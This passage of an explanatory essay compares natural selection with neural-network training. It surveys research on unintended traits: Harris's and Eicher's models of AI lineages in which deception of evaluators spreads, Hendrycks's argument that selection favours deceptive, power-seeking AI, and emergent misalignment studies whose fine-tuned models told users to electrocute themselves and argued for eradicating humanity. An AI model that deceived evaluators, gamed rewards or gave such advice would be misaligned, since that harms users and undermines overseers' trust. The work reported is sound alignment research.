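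Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a larger model, with about four billion parameters, on four tasks in turn. Both methods reached similar accuracy on the tasks themselves. Before and after the training, they also tested general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions:

| Measure | Before training | After evolution strategies | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
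| General knowledge | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Distance moved by the parameters | – | 173 | 1.84 |

The loss of general knowledge is probably real, because that test has thousands of questions. The instruction test has only about 540 prompts, so changes of one or two points could be noise. As a side effect, evolution strategies also improved accuracy in chemistry from 63% to about 69% before the model had trained on any chemistry.

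The largest difference is in how far the parameters moved, and Hoy and colleagues explain it as a random walk. Suppose that changing a parameter has no effect on the score. Its noise then has nothing to do with Zᵢ, so each update moves it at random, with a variance of α²/N. Over T updates the variance grows to α²T/N. Adding this up over d such parameters gives:

squared distance ≈ α²dT/N

The experiment used a step size of 0.00075 and 30 copies, with 100 updates for each task. For four billion parameters, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after all four. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00, so nearly all of the movement was random.

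This is a close counterpart of genetic drift, and it also weakens as the population grows. But using 3,000 copies instead of 30 would take about a hundred times as much computation per update and reduce the distance the parameters move only tenfold. After the first task, they would still have moved almost nine times as far as with GRPO.

Random changes that do not affect the score can still damage abilities that the score doesn't measure. Nothing in the training penalised the loss of general knowledge, just as selection did not preserve the vitamin C gene in animals that ate plenty of fruit. When Hoy and colleagues moved the model's parameters in random directions, the model lost much the same amount of its other abilities as when they moved the parameters in the direction that evolution strategies had taken. GRPO's direction did more damage over the same distance, but GRPO preserved general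 knowledge better because it moved the parameters so little.

A developer could therefore have calculated before training how far evolution strategies would move the model, and expected some abilities it was not being trained on to get worse. The formula does not predict which ones. The model lost general knowledge, but its ability to follow instructions did not clearly decline.

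## Whether training a neural network is enough like natural selection

Developers train nearly all large language models by gradient descent, not by evolution strategies, so the random walk just described is not direct evidence about most models. How much we can learn about them from biology depends on which features gradient descent shares with natural selection.

### The three processes compared

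| Feature | Natural selection | Evolutionary search | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Accidental mutations | Random changes, or edits that a language model proposes | Random starting parameters, the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, randomly sampled answers |
| Population | Many individuals | Tens to thousands of candidates | Usually one network |
| Recombination | Yes, in sexual species | Optional | None in ordinary training |
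| Criterion | Reproduction, in surroundings that keep changing | A score that the designer sets | An error or reward that the designer sets, often a different one at each stage |
| What passes on | Genes, but not what the parent learned | The candidate's code or settings | All of the network's parameters |
| What a designer can do | There is no designer | Inspect candidates, change the score and start again | The same, and also calculate how each parameter affects the score |

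Gradient descent and evolutionary search are more closely related than they appear in the table. With only 30 copies of the model, an update under evolution strategies is mostly noise, but with more copies the noise averages out and the update points roughly along the gradient. Gradient descent is therefore like selection in a very large population, where drift has almost no effect.

Chance also enters through a network's random starting parameters. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes these as a pool of variation. Gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce the error and weakens the others, and nothing adds new variation. This is a reasonable description of training a network to predict text.

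Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection, because the model samples varied answers and the reward determines which kinds become more common. Training can't reward a habit that never appears. If a habit shows up in one answer in a thousand, a batch of 500 answers has about a 39% chance of containing it. Luck therefore matters while the habit is rare, as it does for a new beneficial mutation.

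### Changes that cost a lot, a little or nothing

Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters, θ, as follows:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L

L is the measured error, ∇L lists how fast the error rises as each parameter increases, and η is the step size. For example, a network might have two parameters, x and y, and an error of ½ax². The error is lowest when x is zero, and y doesn't affect it. The gradient is ax for x and zero for y, so each step multiplies x by (1 − ηa) and leaves y unchanged.

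Suppose x and y both start at 1 and η is 0.1. If a is 1, x falls below 0.0001 within 100 steps. If a is 0.001, x is still 0.99 after 100 steps and takes 10,000 steps to fall to 0.37. So gradient descent opposes any change that measurably raises the loss, but it corrects slight defects slowly, and training may end before they are gone. The length of training limits how small a defect gradient descent can remove, much as population size limits how small a defect natural selection can remove.

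Training is noisy in practice because developers calculate each gradient from a small batch of examples. A parameter that affects no example stays at its starting value. If changing a parameter raises the error on some examples and lowers it equally on others, the parameter drifts randomly as the batches vary. Under evolution strategies, even a parameter with no effect drifts. Many developers also shrink all the parameters slightly at every step, so those that do nothing gradually approach zero.

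All this applies to flaws that lower the training score. Natural selection responds to anything that affects reproduction, including things no experimenter would think to test, whereas training responds only to what its examples and scoring rule measure. A habit that harms users without affecting the score is therefore neutral in training. The drift barrier makes large random urges unlikely in humans, but there is no similar reason to rule out a large random flaw in an AI system if the flaw doesn't affect the score.

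### Correlation, structure and history

Correlated responses carry over to gradient descent almost exactly. Suppose that a model has several measurable traits, and let β list how strongly the reward depends on each. Let J be a table of how much each trait changes when each parameter increases slightly. Training to raise the reward changes the parameters by ηJᵀβ, so for a small step the traits change by:

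Δz = ηJJᵀβ

This is the breeder's equation, Δz = Gβ, with ηJJᵀ in place of G. Two traits change together if they depend on the same parameters in the same direction, which is the counterpart of pleiotropy.

Suppose that raising parameter p by one unit makes a model one unit warmer and one unit more flattering, while raising parameter q by one unit makes it one unit warmer and has no other effect. If the reward depends only on warmth, a gradient step with learning rate η raises both parameters by η, so warmth rises by 2η and flattery by η. If the reward also penalises flattery as strongly as it rewards warmth, only q rises, so warmth rises by η and flattery stays the same.

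A breeder may have to wait for a mutation that separates two traits. Gradient descent can adjust billions of parameters at once, so it should separate traits more easily, but only if the score measures the unwanted trait.

Hitchhiking also has a counterpart in training, because reinforcement learning often gives one score to a whole answer. Every habit in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely, including habits that didn't raise the score. Habits that appear in good answers only by chance should average out over many answers, but a habit that regularly appears in them will keep getting credit even if it doesn't raise the score.

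Trained systems, like evolved ones, can also have traits that are by-products of their structure. Earlier language models often miscounted the letters in a word, partly because they usually read text in chunks that could contain several letters. This way of taking in text contributed to the errors even though nobody rewarded miscounting, much as the position of the nerve fibres causes the eye's blind spot.

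Leftovers can survive because gradient descent starts from the parameters a network already has. A tendency that a model acquired while learning to predict text can persist through reinforcement learning if it doesn't lower the reward. An unused gene decays because mutations damage it, but a network loses an unused ability when training on something else changes the parameters that ability depends on. Most researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Erden and Faltings prefer "destructive adaptation" because training on the new task overwrites the old knowledge rather than letting it fade gradually.

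All four routes to unselected traits therefore exist in gradient descent, though chance works differently. The next section covers experiments on language models, which are needed to determine how large the effects are.

### Squirrels, taste and minds that are "grown"

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers "grow" an AI without knowing what structures training will produce. They expect training to produce shallow drives first, like a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts.

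Squirrels' urge to hide nuts works badly. In a few studies, squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hid, apparently because they mostly forgot where the nuts were. Similarly, beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore a visible leak that experimenters have silenced.

Human taste is their other main example. To make people want food because it is nutritious, selection would have had to find genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of which foods are healthy, and for connecting both to what people want to eat. Connecting the taste of sugar to an existing reward system was far easier, and it worked as long as sweet food was usually nourishing.

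They suspect that similar drives, which produce flattery in language models, also partly explain why the models confidently state falsehoods. They also make an argument that does not depend on shallow drives. Even if training produced only coherent planners with long-term goals, a model that wants to help people and a model that wants people to say it is helpful would behave identically in every example where helping and being called helpful go together, so those examples can't determine which goal the model learns. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would pursue something strange, with human extinction as a side effect.

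Neither biological example is a random residue, since hoarding is an adaptation and the taste for sugar is a mismatch. The argument about AI doesn't depend on randomness either. It requires that several goals fit the training examples, that the model learns whichever goal is easiest for training to reach, and that this goal and the intended one lead to different behavior under later conditions. A deterministic process could meet all three requirements.

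Chance matters more for the claim that the proxies are unpredictable. If two training runs with different starting parameters learned different proxies, nobody could tell from the examples alone which one a new run would learn, but if every run learned the same proxy, researchers could find it by experiment.

The squirrel example gives little support to the claim that such traits are unpredictable. A biologist who knew that squirrels have small brains and must survive winter could have predicted some urge to store food. It is harder to predict what a creature will do with such a drive once it has new options. Someone who knew that early humans liked sugar might have expected people to look for honey, but probably not to invent soft drinks.

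Developers can also notice a bad proxy and retrain the model, which natural selection can't do deliberately. This helps only if the problem appears while they can still correct it. Much of the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about whether dangerous proxies will show up early enough, and we can't determine that from analogies with squirrels.

### Whether natural selection had a target

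The writer Kaj Sotala objects to the comparison's premise that evolution "optimised" humans for genetic fitness. He argues that selection favours particular traits at particular times, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. For example, dark colouring helped peppered moths in England hide from birds when soot blackened the trees, but became a disadvantage when the air became cleaner.

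Selection sometimes removes a trait that it earlier favored. A bacterium that makes a poison and its antidote can kill its competitors. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, after which making the poison is an advantage again. A developer who trains a network to classify pictures does not keep reversing the selection criterion in this way. Sotala concludes that an AI should be more likely than an animal to keep doing what it was selected to do.

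He also denies that contraception shows humans abandoning what evolution shaped them to want. People have long limited their families, sometimes by infanticide. Fieldwork published in 1984 recorded that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, ended in infanticide. Selection gave people separate desires for sex, children and other things, and people have always weighed these against one another according to circumstances. Most people still have or want children. If the desire to care for children has lasted through so much change, training an AI to care about people might also work.

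One reply is that the criterion for selection was more constant than the traits it favoured. Moths became darker because dark moths survived better, not because selection switched at random between colours. Similarly, when a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, a tactic that wins early on stops working once the copies learn to counter it, but the program is still rewarded for winning.

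A second reply is that human drives have stayed the same, and that this is the problem. A drive can remain constant while its effects change, especially if it is abstract and leaves the choice of action to reasoning. Curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently.

Sotala accepts that a trained behaviour can have different effects in new conditions. He rejects the stronger claim that human history shows an AI's behaviour will, by default, depart unrecognisably from its intended goal. That seems right, since one species is weak evidence for how far an AI's behaviour would depart from its training. But his point about constancy doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous examples, because a developer can reward approval consistently for years and still get a model that seeks approval instead of trying to help.

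### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, thinks that training a neural network should be compared with what one person learns during life, rather than with natural selection. Natural selection shaped the brain's reward system over many generations. A person then eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and becomes more likely to eat it again. On this account, a liking for ice cream is the expected result of learning from that reward, not a case of training going wrong in new conditions.

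A developer also has far more control than natural selection had. A developer chooses the training data and the rewards, can avoid rewarding harmful behaviour, and can correct a misplaced reward or add examples when a bad habit appears. Natural selection could only change the reward system slightly in later generations, and had no control over what a child would encounter.

Pope accepts that an AI might behave badly in ways nobody rewarded, for instance because of misleading correlations in its training data. But he argues that the ice cream example is not evidence of this.

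Critics reply that this advice amounts to using the right reward, which is the hard part. Developers often train a second network to predict what human raters will like, and they don't know exactly what that network rewards. If an AI keeps learning after its release, developers control how it gets rewards but not what it encounters, which makes its training more like natural selection. They can reduce this problem by collecting data from the AI's use, checking it and then retraining the model in batches.

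As Pope argues, gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime than like natural selection. Training changes the same network that will later act, as learning changes a person's brain, whereas genes only influence how a brain develops and learns. His argument makes the human taste for sugar weaker evidence about AI, but it doesn't show how often developers will reward the wrong thing without noticing.

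### Humans as a success story

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell reaches the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky and Soares. He argues that if evolution's goal is to copy genes, humans are an enormous success. There are about eight billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so by this measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species.

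A species might have become intelligent enough to pursue its own pleasures, stopped breeding and died out. If this had happened often, Cannell would expect archaeologists to have found ruins left by other intelligent species, and they have found none. He adds that evolution provided several safeguards. One is that some people care about having descendants, though many never consciously aim to spread their genes. If other motives for having children failed, the genes behind this desire would become more common.

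The main objection is that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. If a gene helps its carriers have slightly more young than others, but each copy slightly lowers everyone's reproduction, it will spread even if the species shrinks. Population size is therefore the wrong measure of success. By the relative measure, humans do much worse, because many people knowingly have fewer children than they could raise.

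Cannell replies that the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans have not failed completely, and that selection between groups also counts. His evidence counts against the claim that intelligence quickly makes a species fail by every evolutionary standard. It is less reassuring about AI, because a system can score very well for the wrong reasons. An AI that wanted only approval might be useful for years, and so succeed by Cannell's measure, until it found a way to get approval without being useful.

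### Whether kindness was an accident

Soares argued in 2022 that human kindness depended on particular conditions in human evolution. Our ancestors lived in small groups and dealt repeatedly with relatives and familiar partners. They could not calculate the long-term benefit of every favour, so caring about one another was a convenient way to get the benefits of cooperation. A different process, working on a different kind of mind, might produce cooperation in another way. An AI might cooperate only when it calculates that it will benefit, and stop when it no longer needs anyone.

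This argument is about how repeatable an outcome is, not about drift. Selection probably favoured care for relatives and partners, and concern for distant strangers may be an extension of that care. It seems plausible, then, that kindness won't automatically come with intelligence, but whether training can produce it is a separate question.

Training differs from human evolution in ways that could make kindness more likely. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which describes or shows kindness, and developers can reward kind answers directly. But a model can learn to predict what a kind person would say without caring about anyone. Rewarding kind answers also leaves the ambiguity that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, since a model that is kind and one that only appears kind would often give the same answers.

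### Natural selection among AI systems

So far this section has compared natural selection with the training of one network. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will also act between AI systems. He argued that they meet all of the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which amount to Darwin's three ingredients. He expects companies and governments under competitive pressure to adopt the most effective systems and give them more autonomy. He also expects these systems to become deceptive and seek power, because natural selection usually favours selfishness and allows altruism only in special circumstances, such as among relatives.

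The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are a bare minimum. Dog breeding meets them too, yet breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs. Selfishness usually wins when nobody guides selection, but when people decide which animals breed, the outcome depends on what those people want.

Boudry and Friederich also list ways in which AI development differs from typical evolution. Companies copy ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of changing it in small steps. Engineers also predict which variants are likely to work, but Boudry and Friederich think it matters more that engineers guide selection. Even if all the variation were random, a developer who discarded aggressive systems would not be selecting for aggression.

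Competition does not have to change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque. But they point out that breeders also worked without understanding genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but breeders still controlled which plants they kept.

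They do not claim that a domesticated AI would be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for computing power.

Comparing training to domestication weakens the case for expecting neural networks to be selfish by default. It is weaker evidence against unselected traits, because livestock developed harmful side effects even when humans closely controlled their breeding.

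Another objection is that an AI might hide its selfishness from its developers. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with a reason to hide selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it has to explain. For deception to evolve, it would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They knew of no compelling reason to expect this.

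### Models of AI lineages

Two mathematical models from 2026 suggest how deception might build up even though people control selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors. People can't control the probabilities with which each program proposes new programs, but they do control its fitness, defined as the computing power they give to its descendants.

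Because the programs make large, directed changes, fitness may not rise, and a line of programs could keep designing worse successors. Harris therefore also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, however small, of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. Good designs then persist, and nearly the whole population eventually has a fitness close to the highest that any reachable program can have.

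To study deception, he splits fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

f_C is the fitness that a program gains from real capability, and f_D is what it gains by deceiving its human evaluators. The two parts evolve independently. The total can reach its maximum only if both parts do, so selection increases deception as well as capability.

For instance, suppose capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 3. An honest program with full capability has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable program that deceives as well as possible has 13. If both make locked copies, the deceptive line grows 1.3 times as fast each generation. After 20 generations, it will have grown about 190 times as much as the honest one.

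The model partly answers Boudry and Friederich, because none of the programs has to start out selfish or understand selection. Deception spreads because evaluators reward it, which makes it objective gaming and not an unselected trait. Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but deceiving people would no longer help them.

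The result depends on the assumption that deception adds to fitness. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and cut off their computing power, f_D would be negative and selection would favour honesty. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any change in how evaluators behave. Only measurement can show whether deception adds to fitness in practice.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives chance a larger role. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", each with one number for its effect on a test score and another for its true value to the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value. Models with higher scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation.

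If ρ is the correlation between the two numbers, and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

With no correlation the share is 25%, and with ρ = 0.8 it is about 10%. In the simplest simulations, which had no mutation, selection on the test score raised the share from 25% to about 35% with no correlation, and the share was zero with perfect correlation. Different deceptive beliefs spread in different runs, because copying whole models lets a belief take over by drift or by being in the same model as high-scoring beliefs.

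Eicher then let beliefs mutate. Under strong selection, the average test score rose from about 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value stayed slightly below zero. Eicher also tested remedies. Making evaluators better at recognising true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Updating the tests to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value when used alone. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by about 9 points and raised true value without significantly changing test scores. Eicher didn't test these in pairs, so it is unclear whether all of them are necessary.

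These "beliefs" are pairs of random numbers, and a deceptive one involves no intention to deceive. The simulation is closer to evolutionary search among versions of a model than to gradient descent within one. It shows that harmful traits can spread by chance when a test measures value imperfectly, but not how often this happens to real models. Chance could matter a lot in real lineages, since a company may build its next model on only one or two earlier ones, although it can also examine those models before it chooses.

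## Side effects of training in language models

Researchers can directly measure changes in a language model that training caused but did not reward. They save a copy of the model after each update, ask every copy the same questions, and see what else changed as the rewarded score rose.

### The Price equation for a language model

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, derives the Price equation for reinforcement learning, as an earlier section did for animals. The population is all the answers a model might give to a set of prompts, each with a probability. An update makes some answers more likely and others less.

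The calculation needs two numbers for each answer. The trait score, s, measures how much of some property the answer has. It could be 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The probability ratio, ω, is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If T is the average trait score over everything the model might answer, an update changes it by:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω · Δs)

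As before, the first term measures selection and the second measures transmission, which here means changes in the same answer's score between versions of the model. Transmission is zero for any trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer's text. For example, an answer that agrees with the user does so whichever version of the model gives it.

Suppose a model has four possible answers, each with a probability of 25%, and the first and third agree with the user. An update changes the probabilities to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so the ratios of new to old probability (ω) are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The trait s is 1 for answers that agree with the user and 0 for the others. The covariance of ω and s is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or (1.6 + 0.8)/4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. This equals the rise in agreement from 50% to 60%.

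Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it but training changes its level by making answers that have it more or less likely.

### From a toy model to internal features

The first experiment used a table of probabilities instead of a neural network, with 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward, and some answers had a trait that never affected the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common if good answers tended to have it and less common if bad answers did, although the rewards were the same in every version of the experiment.

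Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. In five versions of the training, each prompt also contained a hint, for example that another person had suggested D. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no hints. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They did three training runs of each version, with 100 updates per run.

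The test of how far models followed hints used 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. It measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option than when the hint suggested another. This difference is 0 if hints have no effect and 1 if the model always follows them. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, the difference was close to 0 at the end of training.

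In the last experiment, the traits were features of the network's internal activity. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into thousands of features that vary in how active they are. Soubki and colleagues chose 15 features of a two-billion-parameter model before training it on mathematical word problems. Five were more active in correct answers, five in wrong answers, and five controls had almost no correlation with correctness. They trained only the later layers of the network, so training did not change the feature activity that a given answer produced.

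Features correlated with correct answers generally became more active on average, and those correlated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first five of 20 updates, but the share of correct answers kept rising after that. For the ten non-control features, the change calculated from the Price equation correlated at 0.98 with the change measured in fresh samples.

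When all the layers were trained, the second term of the equation mattered too. One feature was more active in the answers that the first three updates made more likely, which by itself would have raised its average activity by about 0.10. But the same answers also came to activate the feature less, which lowered the average by about 0.15, so it fell overall.

### Why the close fit is not a forecast

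Nobody can calculate ω without the updated model, so the correlation of 0.98 does not show that the equation can predict a change before the update. In the example with four answers, the calculation used the new probabilities of 40% and 20%, which already add up to the new level of 60%. The equation holds by definition for any update. The calculated and measured changes differed slightly because the researchers had to estimate both from samples of 512 answers.

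Soubki and colleagues' equation explains exactly why a trait has changed, but it doesn't predict how the trait will change next. They make the same point and call the equation an accounting mechanism. A forecast would also need a theory of how the ratios and trait scores will change as training goes on.

A developer can still use the accounting to see that a trait is spreading because it occurs in highly rewarded answers, and can then subtract a penalty for that trait from the reward. Breeders do something similar when they select for both milk yield and fertility.

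### Whether following hints was unselected

The reward in the arithmetic experiment never mentioned hints, but copying them could still earn it. The model had to give its answer almost immediately, with no room for working, and a model that cannot do the sum has to guess. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time:

| Training hints that were right | Correct answers from copying the hint | Correct answers from guessing | Followed wrong hints after training? |
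|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | No |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | No |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | Almost always |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | Almost always |
| 90% | 90% | 25% | Almost always |

The model learned to follow hints in exactly the versions where doing so beat guessing. Training therefore selected the habit directly, for its effect on the score. The habit became harmful when all the hints in the test were wrong, so the harm came from a mismatch between training and use. Training with uninformative hints prevented the habit, which also fits this explanation.

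The paper's opening example has the same problem. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long, and Soubki and colleagues present the tail as a trait that goes with success without causing it. But in the 1982 experiment they cite, Malte Andersson glued extra length onto some males' tails and those males attracted more mates, so female choice favoured the tail itself.

Andersson's method would work well for language models. A researcher could take a rewarded answer, add or remove a habit such as a cheerful opening line, and score it again. If the reward stays the same but the habit still spreads during training, the habit is a true hitchhiker. The clearest case so far is the toy experiment, in which the researchers designed the trait to have no effect on reward. It shows that hitchhiking can happen under this kind of training, but not how much happens in a working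 model.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates an unintended habit of the company's models, which began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used it more.

One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT was Nerdy, which came with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy answers were only 2.5% of the total but contained two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training task with and without creature words. In 76% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

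Within the Nerdy personality, training selected for answers with goblins, though nobody intended it to. The reward may have favoured goblins themselves or a playful style that often included them, and the goblins were hitchhikers only in the second case.

The habit also spread to answers where this reward did not apply. During training, creature words became more common under the Nerdy instructions and increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. This looks like a correlated response, since the same parameters produce the model's text under every personality. The habit could then pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI reused some of its models' answers as training examples. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also found a suspicious number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.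 GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI's explanation is convincing but not conclusive, because the company does not report repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test. Mentions fell after it withdrew the personality in March 2026, but this shows only that the Nerdy instructions triggered the habit, not that the reward created it.

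These mentions of goblins did little harm, and people noticed them because the word is so odd. The same process could make a model recommend one brand of medicine slightly more often, which would be much harder to spot.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a more serious side effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaved well, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

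They also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant giving bad code to people who had no reason to want it.

The harmful answers are a much better example of an unselected trait than the copied hints. The training examples contained no threats or dangerous advice, and telling someone to electrocute themselves does not help a model write insecure code.

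Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even aesthetic preferences. Some have also produced it by rewarding models for exploiting flaws in the scoring of harmless tasks. Gaming an objective is itself a selected trait, but on this evidence unselected traits can develop alongside it.

### How often it happens

In the largest replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein point out that the original study's headline rate of about 20% came from eight questions its researchers had picked for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

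They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 models with openly available parameters, ranging in size from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they trusted. In the completions from one large model, the speaker ended the friendship when the copy was trained on secure code, and confronted the person with a gun when it was trained on insecure code. Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10, and a model counted as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the copy trained on secure code.

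Schreiber and Goldstein did this twice for each model, using a different random seed each time. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and it determines such things as the order of the training examples. Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were misaligned with both seeds. Three more were misaligned with one seed, and the other seven with neither.

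Two runs are too few to classify a model reliably. If fine-tuning made a model misaligned in half of all runs, two runs would put it in the "both" group a quarter of the time, in the "neither" group a quarter of the time, and between the two the rest of the time. A result that is significant with only one of the two seeds also doesn't prove that the runs really differed. For one 70-billion-parameter model, the gap between the insecure and secure copies was 2.1 points with one seed and 1.0 with the other, and only the larger gap was significant.

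The models often learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein searched the saved copies from each training run for the last one with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this copy had already learned at least 90% of the task, and in the other two it had learned 75% and 87%. They could not access saved copies of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of its misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

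The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. That seems right for models trained on insecure code, but too general. When they fine-tuned the same kinds of model on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and early stopping could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of task performance. Stopping early may also hide a tendency toward misalignment instead of preventing it. Given adversarial prompts, one of the two consistently misaligned models behaved much the same whether or not its training had been stopped early.

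Studies with other training data also find that the effect is common. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports three new datasets that led small models to give misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and finds the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside those subjects. The low success rate in the replication is therefore probably better evidence about insecure code than about emergent misalignment in general.

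Part of the disagreement about emergent misalignment comes from how researchers measure it. Most have another language model judge the answers, and *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* found that this method detected emergent misalignment even after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data. People who read the answers found that many did not fit the definition. Domingues and colleagues therefore test eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, exclude questions close to the training subject, and compare each model with a copy trained on good answers to the same prompts. These copies showed almost no effect. Models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways.

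Incidental features of the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a model by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it did not return when they trained the model on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model a second time.

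### Why insecure code changes other behaviour

One explanation is that the harmful answers are left over from learning to predict text, some of which is hostile or criminal. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning on insecure code undoes some of the later training in good behaviour, so the older tendencies return. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more, which fits this account.

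The original text predictor's tendencies probably contribute to the misalignment, but they can't be the whole explanation. If fine-tuning simply restored the text predictor, the fine-tuned models should give similar answers to it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared them question by question. The fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores usually differed from the text predictor's, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3 across questions. The control with educational code is also evidence against simple restoration, because the same kind of code should have undone the same safety training.

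Another explanation is that the harmful answers are a by-product of a more general tendency. A model could lower its error on the training examples by learning to write insecure code only when someone asks for code, or by becoming more willing to harm users in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow version but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. Gradient descent would then tend to reach the general version first, and the model would also give harmful advice.

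The two behaviours should rise together if they depend on the same parameters in the same direction, as in the breeder's equation for neural networks given earlier. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for this link in two models that had already become misaligned. They calculated how training on each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code would change the model's parameters, and how closely that change matched the change from training on the model's own harmful answers.

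A randomly chosen example of insecure code matched the harmful answers better than a randomly chosen secure example 60% of the time in one model and 87% in the other. If insecure code had no special link to those answers, the figure would be 50%. This link is roughly what breeders call a genetic correlation, but the models were measured after fine-tuning, which may itself have strengthened it.

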